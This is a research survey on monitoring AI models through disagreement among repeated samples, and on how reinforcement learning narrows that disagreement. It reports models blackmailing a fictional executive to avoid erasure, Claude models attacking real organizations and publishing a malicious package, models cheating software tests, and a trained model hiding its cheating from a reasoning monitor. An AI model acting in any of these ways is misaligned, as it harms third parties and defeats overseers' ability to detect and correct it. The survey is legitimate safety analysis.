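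The effect of model size was less clear. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, and those results were very noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned where the lowest point was before they could follow the steps to it reliably.

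### A ratio can hide a constant danger

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) conclude from these results, in a blog summary, that incoherence, rather than systematic misalignment, increasingly dominates failures as tasks get harder. But error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much repeated error remains. If the bias part, which is the repeated error, stays at 0.10 while the variance part grows from 0.10 to 0.30, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. If the two parts then shrink to 0.04 and 0.12, the ratio is still 75%, but the model is much safer.

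RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that larger models were more coherent in most of the settings tested, and that the paper and especially its publicity emphasize the exceptions. The results on easy questions support this objection, but it does not affect the finding about length. RobertM also gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, whose error-incoherence is close to 100%. That figure does not measure whether the model would pursue a harmful goal consistently, and a rock would count as extremely coherent by the same metric.

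The most important objection for a safety monitor is that the study effectively assumes away deceptive schemers, models that hide their aims. A model that planned to misbehave later could answer normally on the study's tasks, which were ordinary questions, software repairs and questions about attitudes. Adding errors over many questions also gives every question equal weight, so one harmful action that a model takes every time could go unnoticed among thousands of random mistakes.

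Hägele and colleagues partly anticipate this. They divide bias into how far a model departs, on average, from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They believe the second kind hardly affected their tasks, but worry that it would come to dominate in capable models with badly specified objectives. They also narrowed the measure's name from "incoherence" in their conference abstract to "error-incoherence" in the current paper.

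The results are encouraging for catching unintentional failures on long tasks, where more of the error varies from run to run, but they are weak evidence about deliberate misconduct.

### Blackmail resampled from every sentence

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a more obviously dangerous decision. In a fictional scenario, a model called Alex manages a company's email and learns that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will erase Alex within minutes. Other emails reveal that Johnson is having an affair. The researchers tested four reasoning models: two from the Qwen family, one based on Llama, and DeepSeek R1.

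For each model, they collected 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail. For each sentence in a chain, they kept only the text before it and had the model continue from there 100 times. A second model sorted the outcomes into six types: explicit blackmail, veiled threats, reporting Johnson's conduct to others, deception, a professional appeal, and acceptance. Because every original chain ended in blackmail, the experiment doesn't measure how often these models produce blackmail.

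The researchers measured a sentence's importance by the KL divergence between the distributions of outcomes with and without it. Models often restate an idea after the sentence that first expressed it is removed, so a stricter version of the measure uses only continuations in which nothing similar reappears.

Sentences about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect. They usually disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them changed the distribution by only 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes, a change of 0.003 would be about the size of a shift from 50% to 54%. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to threaten Johnson with exposure, had a larger effect and were harder to remove.

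A reader looking for alarming statements might therefore concentrate on the wrong sentences. The results suggest that a monitor that resamples should branch before the model settles on a plan, when different outcomes are still likely. Inserted sentences had the largest effect when the model had produced them at that point. Some of these, such as sentences expressing doubt or an alternative, reduced blackmail by up to 100%, whereas handwritten sentences had almost no effect. So at some points in chains that ended in blackmail, the outcome could still have changed.

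Some influences are spread across many sentences. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model a misleading hint about a multiple-choice question and selected chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied longer and longer portions of these chains into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers for each portion. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, so there was no single point where a monitor could have found the decision.

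### Attacks on real systems

The incidents Anthropic investigated are rare evidence of how serious misconduct varies between runs. In each case, a Claude model was looking for hidden text on a fictional company's computers as a security exercise. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a faulty setup left the connection open, and the model attacked real organizations. When Anthropic resampled the runs, whether the conduct recurred depended on the model and the point where resampling began.

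Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. The exercise's fictional company had nearly the same name, and the model assumed that the real one was part of the test. In all four runs it recognized that the system was real, but that never made it stop. These runs don't show how often such attacks happen, but a monitor that compared them would have found agreement on the attack.

When Anthropic resampled the most aggressive of the four from key moments, Opus 4.7 engaged with the real system about 69% of the time. Only 1.5% of the samples included reasoning that questioned who owned the system or whether the model had permission. The samples took different actions but almost always shared the same faulty assumption. Changing the context was more revealing than resampling. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced engagement to about 23%, and a direct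 note from the operator reduced it to zero.

A single good run can be misleading. In one run, an internal research model broke into a company's system, recognized that the company was real, and stopped. Anthropic first took this as encouraging, but when researchers resampled from that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the samples. If each further ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If the decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

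Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In continuations resampled from just before it committed to this plan, the model acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time. Another test from the same point counted only whether the model went ahead on its next turn, which it did about 77% of the time. The apparent disagreement therefore depends on what the monitor counts as an unsafe action.

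Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise to compare models. The last two columns below are calculated from the rates, treating all runs of a model as samples of one task. This is a simplification, because each run was shaped by an auditing model that actively tried to provoke misconduct.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Majority share | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
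| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.53 |

A disagreement monitor would rate Mythos 5 as less worrying than Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, although Mythos 5 did severe harm more than twice as often.

Judging each sample's content would avoid this mistake. With ten samples, the chance of seeing at least one severely harmful action would be about 72% even for Sonnet 5. But if the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless samples, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of ten harmless samples about 40% of the time.

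### Few alarms are real when misconduct is rare

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common misconduct is. If a share p of runs is unsafe, and the monitor catches a share r of these and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If 1 run in 1,000 is unsafe, a monitor that catches 80% of unsafe runs and flags 5% of safe ones is right in only about 1.6% of its alarms. A flagged run is still about 16 times as likely to be unsafe as a run picked at random, so the monitor could be useful for choosing which runs to examine. An alarm would be a poor reason to stop an agent automatically.

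The incidents suggest that the worst misconduct is much rarer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into real organizations' systems in 6 of 141,006 reviewed runs, or about 1 in 23,500. These were security tests in which the models may have had internet access and ran without their usual safeguards, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The table shows how the share of alarms that are real changes, assuming the monitor still catches 80% of unsafe runs.

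| Unsafe runs | Real alarms with 5% false alarms | Real alarms with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 44% |
| 1 in 23,500 | 0.07% | 3% |

A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is unsafe, and a monitor catches 80% of unsafe runs but also flags 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 runs, it raises 80 real alarms and 4,995 false ones. If another model confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 2% of the false ones, about 172 alarms remain, of which 72, or 42%, are real. Anthropic used two stages like this in its later, broader search. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the seven runs that made up the already known incidents, and nothing else as serious.

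Harmless variation between runs would make a false alarm rate as low as 5% hard to achieve. In Mehta's study, Llama used at least four different action sequences on 104 of the 200 questions. An alarm set off by that much variation would flag more than half of the questions, although Llama's majority answer was right on nearly three quarters of them. Open-ended tasks allow even more acceptable action sequences.

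Comparing what actions do, rather than how the agent carries them out, should reduce such alarms. When Anthropic resampled Opus 4.7, for example, it separated actions that only read data from those that changed data, scanned the system or tried to get around a login. The categories still have to be narrow enough to distinguish a harmful deletion from a routine one.

### The cost of repeated runs

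Repeating a short task costs little. Mehta estimates that running one question three times costs $0.03 to $0.15 in total, depending on the model. But the runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so ten copies of one would take 100 to 340 hours. Macar and colleagues' method is even more demanding. Continuing a 100-sentence chain 100 times from each sentence takes 10,000 continuations, or about as much text as 5,000 complete chains. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

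A live monitor could avoid most of the extra compute by resampling only before actions that are hard to undo. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions, three of which delete data, send messages or change access rights. Drawing nine extra samples before every action would add 540 proposed actions, while doing so only before those three would add 27. If all proposals take about the same compute, that increases the run's compute by 45% instead of 900%. The saving depends on identifying the risky actions in advance, and the monitor would miss harm that builds up through steps that each look routine.

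## What training does to disagreement

How much a model's samples disagree depends on its training as well as the task. Developers often improve reasoning by rewarding right answers, which makes a model more accurate but narrows the range of answers and methods in its samples. When the narrowing is severe, researchers call it diversity collapse. This collapse can weaken a disagreement monitor, especially if the training rewards agreement itself.

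### How rewards narrow a model's samples

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, set out the steps of GRPO, a widely used algorithm for it:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
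2. A program gives each response a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. GRPO turns each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that every token of a response with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token of one with a negative advantage less probable. It limits the size of each change.

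If two of eight responses are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right responses have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the problem has no effect on the model.

The next group of responses comes from the adjusted model, so a method that was rewarded appears more often and receives more rewards. Training can't reward a method that never appears. In a group of eight responses, a method that the model uses 30% of the time has about a 94% chance of appearing at least once, while one that it uses 1% of the time has about an 8% chance.

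The usual training objective does not itself favor one right method over another. Its ideal solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the penalty for departing from the original model. Two equally rewarded responses keep the same ratio. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, used a simulation to investigate why right methods disappear anyway. Their simplified model chose among 300 responses, including two groups of right ones that stood for different methods. Even when both methods started with equal probability, chance differences between small groups of samples accumulated until one dominated.

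In 92.4% of 900 runs, some of which started with unequal methods, one method became so rare within 1,000 updates that a group of samples would contain fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of these methods recovered in the next 200 updates.

Developers often track this narrowing through policy entropy ("policy" is the term for the model in training). At each position in a response, they compute −Σ p log p over the probabilities of every possible next token, then average over positions and responses. But policy entropy can rise while final answers become more alike, so a developer who tracks only policy entropy can miss a loss of disagreement. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with the models they started from, using 32 samples per mathematics problem. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, policy entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while the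 entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

### More reliable answers, fewer solvable problems

If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaged over several problems, pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model solves each of three problems half the time, and another solves them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003. The second model has the higher pass@1, 0.60 against 0.50, but its pass@256 is only 0.85, while the first model's is practically 1.

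In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improved models' accuracy on a single attempt, but that the original models often solved more problems when allowed many attempts. They concluded that RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning abilities beyond what the original model had. Others replied that this pattern holds only in fields where the original model was already well trained.

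Wu and colleagues compared which problems models solved before and after training, allowing thousands of attempts at most problems. One trained model solved 48 problems that the original had never solved, but it no longer solved 175 others. On a set of leg-counting puzzles, training raised the success rate on one attempt from 4% to 28%. With 1,024 attempts, however, the original model solved 40% of the puzzles and the trained one solved 30%.

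Results from so many attempts should be read with some caution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model may guess a few correctly in 8,192 attempts.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues found that the losses came from problems the model had rarely solved. They drew 256 samples per problem from a small model before and after training. Of the problems the model solved in one to four samples before training, about 17% had no correct answers afterwards and 61% stayed in the same range. They attribute the losses to training on groups of eight responses. A group for a hard problem usually contains no correct response, so easier problems determine how the model changes, and these changes can make correct answers to hard problems even rarer.

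### Overtraining on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most of the training is spent on problems where it can no longer improve pass@k for large k. If p is the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. For k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is 0, but less than a trillionth when p is 1/8. Further training on a problem that the model already solves in one of eight attempts therefore seems to do nothing for pass@256, yet it keeps narrowing the model's responses.

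However, one success in eight attempts can be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 4% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only 72%. Chen and colleagues allow for this in their proposed remedy by averaging over the success rates that could have produced the observed result. By that calculation, problems with no success in eight attempts still account for 97% of the possible benefit.

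Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs (full passes through the set). After the fifth epoch, accuracy on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on new problems stayed near 72%. On two harder sets, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% over the last 15 epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

In another experiment, they trained separate versions of the model, each only on problems that the original had solved zero, one, four or eight times in eight attempts. Training on the unsolved problems raised pass@256 above the original model's, while training on problems it had solved more often could lower it. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, although more problems went from solvable to unsolved. A fall in pass@k therefore doesn't prove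 that the model has learned nothing new.

When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, training can only make those answers less probable. This might also help a disagreement monitor, because it should make the model less likely to settle on one wrong answer, but the study did not test this.

### What lower entropy can mean

Lower entropy is not necessarily harmful. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, divide the entropy of a model's complete responses to a problem into three parts:

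total entropy = entropy of being right or wrong + p × entropy among right responses + (1 − p) × entropy among wrong responses

where p is the chance of a right response. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the first part falls from 1 bit to 0.47 simply because the model makes fewer mistakes. The entropy among right responses can fall because the model words the same solution more uniformly, or because it has lost some methods of solution. Only the last of these is a loss of useful diversity.

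Yu and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six versions of RLVR. Policy entropy did not predict which version would be most accurate. One version drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet raised the larger model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 36% to 71%. The effective number of distinct correct methods fell in every trained model they could assess, but the models kept between 84% and almost 100% of it. Models that kept more methods tended to have a higher pass@64, but this is weak evidence because there were only five or six models of each size.

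After training, wrong responses still had higher token entropy than right ones in all 12 comparisons, which is encouraging for monitors that use token probabilities. In 10 of the 12, the difference remained statistically clear when the researchers compared responses to the same problems. However, higher token entropy does not mean that the wrong responses disagreed in their final answers.

The narrowing may worsen with longer training. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove under certain assumptions that GRPO and two related algorithms eventually concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy per problem. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly under five training methods. Yu and colleagues trained for only one epoch, which may be why they found much milder losses.

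### Remedies and their measured effects

Researchers have tried to preserve diversity by training less, choosing different problems, or bringing back methods that are disappearing.

| Remedy | Change to training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping (Chen and colleagues) | 5 epochs instead of 20 | On one set, pass@256 ended 1.5 points below the original model instead of 3.0, but pass@1 rose by 11.6 points instead of 14.5 |
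| Bayesian Boundary Gating (Chen and colleagues) | Concentrates on problems with few or no successes | On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 63.3%, against 53.3% for the original model and 46.7% for GRPO |
| Targeted Adaptive Replay (Li, Galhotra and Cardie) | Retrains the model on its own earlier right solutions when they become less probable | Average pass@8 was 61.1%, against 60.2% for GRPO; recovered about two fifths of the embedding diversity that GRPO lost |
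| Evolution strategies (Ba and colleagues) | Tests randomly altered copies of the model and moves towards the better ones | Average pass@32 was higher than for GRPO and the original model, but pass@1 improved less than with GRPO |
| Mesh Learning (Huang and colleagues) | Suggests several methods per problem and balances the model's progress on them | Up to 13.4 points more accurate than other training methods |

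Some of these gains rest on little data. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain of Bayesian Boundary Gating over the original model amounts to three problems. Preserving correct methods doesn't guarantee useful disagreement, because a model can solve most problems in several ways and still give the same wrong answer every time on others. None of these tests measured how well disagreement detected errors.

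### Are the remaining errors more often unanimous?

The most relevant measurement for a monitor would be the share of errors on which all sampled chains agree, measured before and after training. None of these studies reports it, but several report related measurements.

The closest evidence comes from Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, who grouped 256 samples per problem by final answer. Training reduced the entropy of these answers at every level of difficulty, including on problems the original models almost never solved. Since accuracy on those problems barely improved, most of the lost variety must have been among wrong answers. The study tested only mathematics problems and two models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

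The voting results also suggest that samples became more alike after training. For the smaller model, a vote over 256 samples raised accuracy by 11.4 points before training (from 60.6% to 72.0%) but by only 6.6 points afterward (from 74.2% to 80.8%).

Studies of calibration offer similar evidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average confidence and increased its calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362. However, a model's confidence and the agreement among its samples need not change together. Althoubi found that wrong answers matched more often with reasoning switched on, but the weights were the same in both modes, so this finding does not establish how training affects disagreement either.

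Training on human preferences can also change where a model's uncertainty appears. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the original Llama 2 with its chat version, which was trained this way. In the chat version, a larger share of the variance in answers came from rewording the question. Sampling repeatedly from one wording would therefore miss more of the model's uncertainty, which strengthens the case for varying the prompt when monitoring.

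There is also a theoretical reason to expect unanimous errors. Suppose a model can't tell 100 similar questions apart, and answer A is right for 60 of them and answer B for 40. If it answers A with probability q, its expected reward per question is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. A model that maximizes its reward will therefore always answer A. It will be wrong on 40 questions with no disagreement at all, although a 60–40 split would represent its uncertainty correctly. Weather ensembles whose spread is too small have a similar fault, but forecasters can train a neural network with a score that penalizes too little spread. A reward for right answers contains no such penalty.

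Reducing disagreement somewhat can still improve calibration, because pretrained models that reason before answering can be underconfident. Training may first remove this excess disagreement and only later reduce disagreement too much.

Even if a larger share of the errors becomes unanimous, unanimous answers can become more trustworthy. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 questions.

| | Before training | After training |
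|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 200 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 80 | 100 |
| Unanimous and right | 200 | 650 |
| Share of errors that are unanimous | 20% | 50% |
| Error rate of unanimous answers | 29% | 13% |

After training, the monitor's highest possible AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.70 because a larger share of errors are unanimous. But a user who trusts only unanimous answers is better off, because a smaller share of those answers are wrong. Developers need to measure both shares after training, since neither can be calculated from accuracy, pass@k or policy entropy.

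### Rewarding agreement itself

Some methods train a model on problems without known answers by rewarding agreement among its answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each problem several times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct. Every sample that gives this answer earns a reward.

Suppose that 55% of a model's samples give the same wrong answer and 45% give the right one. Each round multiplies the weight of the majority answer by e, about 2.72, and rescales the shares so that they sum to 1. This is the ideal solution given earlier, with a reward of 1 and β = 1. After one round, the wrong answer's share is

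0.55e / (0.55e + 0.45) = 0.77

and two further rounds raise it to 90% and 96%.

| Rounds | Wrong samples | Entropy (bits) | Chance that ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.99 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 77% | 0.78 | 7% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.47 | 35% |
| 3 | 96% | 0.24 | 67% |

Disagreement thus vanishes as the error grows. If the right answer had started with 55%, the same three rounds would have reduced the error rate from 45% to 4%. A disagreement monitor would give that model the same scores as the one whose error grew.

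The example assumes that the vote always identifies the more common answer. With nine samples, the answer that 45% of chains reach would win about 38% of the time, so chance in the first rounds could decide which answer takes over. Drawing more samples reduces this risk but doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two sources of error and gives less weight to votes that might change with new samples. Its method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

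Several experiments have produced the kind of failure in the example. *Hi-TTRL* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. The reward for agreement rose almost to its maximum, while the share of right answers fell to nearly zero. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared majority-vote rewards with rewards based on the true answers, using the same model and problems. The majority share rose significantly faster with majority-vote rewards, so part of the added agreement came from the choice of reward rather than from learning the right answers.

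In an extreme case from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer 0 to different science problems. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated in its reasoning that 68.4 grams of sugar were needed, but gave 0 as its final answer. All the samples agreed, so the model received full reward. A monitor comparing final answers would have found nothing wrong, but a reader of the reasoning could have noticed the contradiction.

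Majority-vote rewards can also improve a model at first, before it learns to exploit them, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). They are riskier on hard problems, where *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority is wrong much more often. *Hi-TTRL* gave the model hints before the vote when its answers showed little agreement, and the model's share of right answers then kept improving.

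Agreement can also stay informative after such training. *RESTRAIN* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model, giving different weights to different votes and problems. After training, the majority answer's chance of being right still fell almost linearly as the majority got smaller. This test used the training problems, so it doesn't show that the relationship holds on new ones.

The failure may be easier to catch during training than afterwards, because a monitor that sees only the finished model has no training history to use. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how often the majority answer to each problem changes from one round to the next. These changes become rarer before one answer takes over completely. Since this happens whether that answer is right or wrong, the method uses further signals from the training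 history to distinguish the two cases.

A safer reward would make correct answers more similar to each other and keep incorrect ones different from each other, as in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, but this requires knowing the correct answers.

### Training on a signal that a monitor uses

Training with an imperfect checker can also make a model misbehave consistently. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied checkers that make systematic mistakes, such as always accepting a certain kind of wrong answer, and found that the damage depended on the pattern of the mistakes rather than their number. If a checker accepts a particular kind of cheating every time, training may reinforce it until the model cheats in the same way in most samples.

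OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model trained to repair software so that the project's tests passed. The model found two ways to cheat by making the tests pass without a real repair, and these worked in nearly all of its training tasks. GPT-4o monitored the model's reasoning and actions and caught such attempts effectively, because the model often stated its plan openly.

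OpenAI then trained a version that lost reward whenever a monitor, which saw its reasoning but not its actions, found signs of cheating. This version cheated less often and completed more tasks honestly. When it did cheat, the monitor almost always missed it because the reasoning no longer revealed the model's intentions.

OpenAI did not report how much the model's samples disagreed. A monitor that compares actions might still work after such training, because it doesn't rely on the model to describe its plans. If some runs cheated and others did not, their actions would still differ. But a monitor that compares reasoning could stop working, since the reasoning in honest and cheating runs might be similar.

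The result is more directly relevant to a developer who is considering penalizing disagreement. A model could avoid the penalty by becoming more accurate, but it could also repeat the same wrong answer or unsafe action every time, which wouldn't require it to hide anything. Developers can keep the monitor's score out of the reward, but rewarding right answers will still tend to reduce disagreement. Developers therefore need to retest the monitor after each round of training, on cases where they know whether the model was right or misbehaved.
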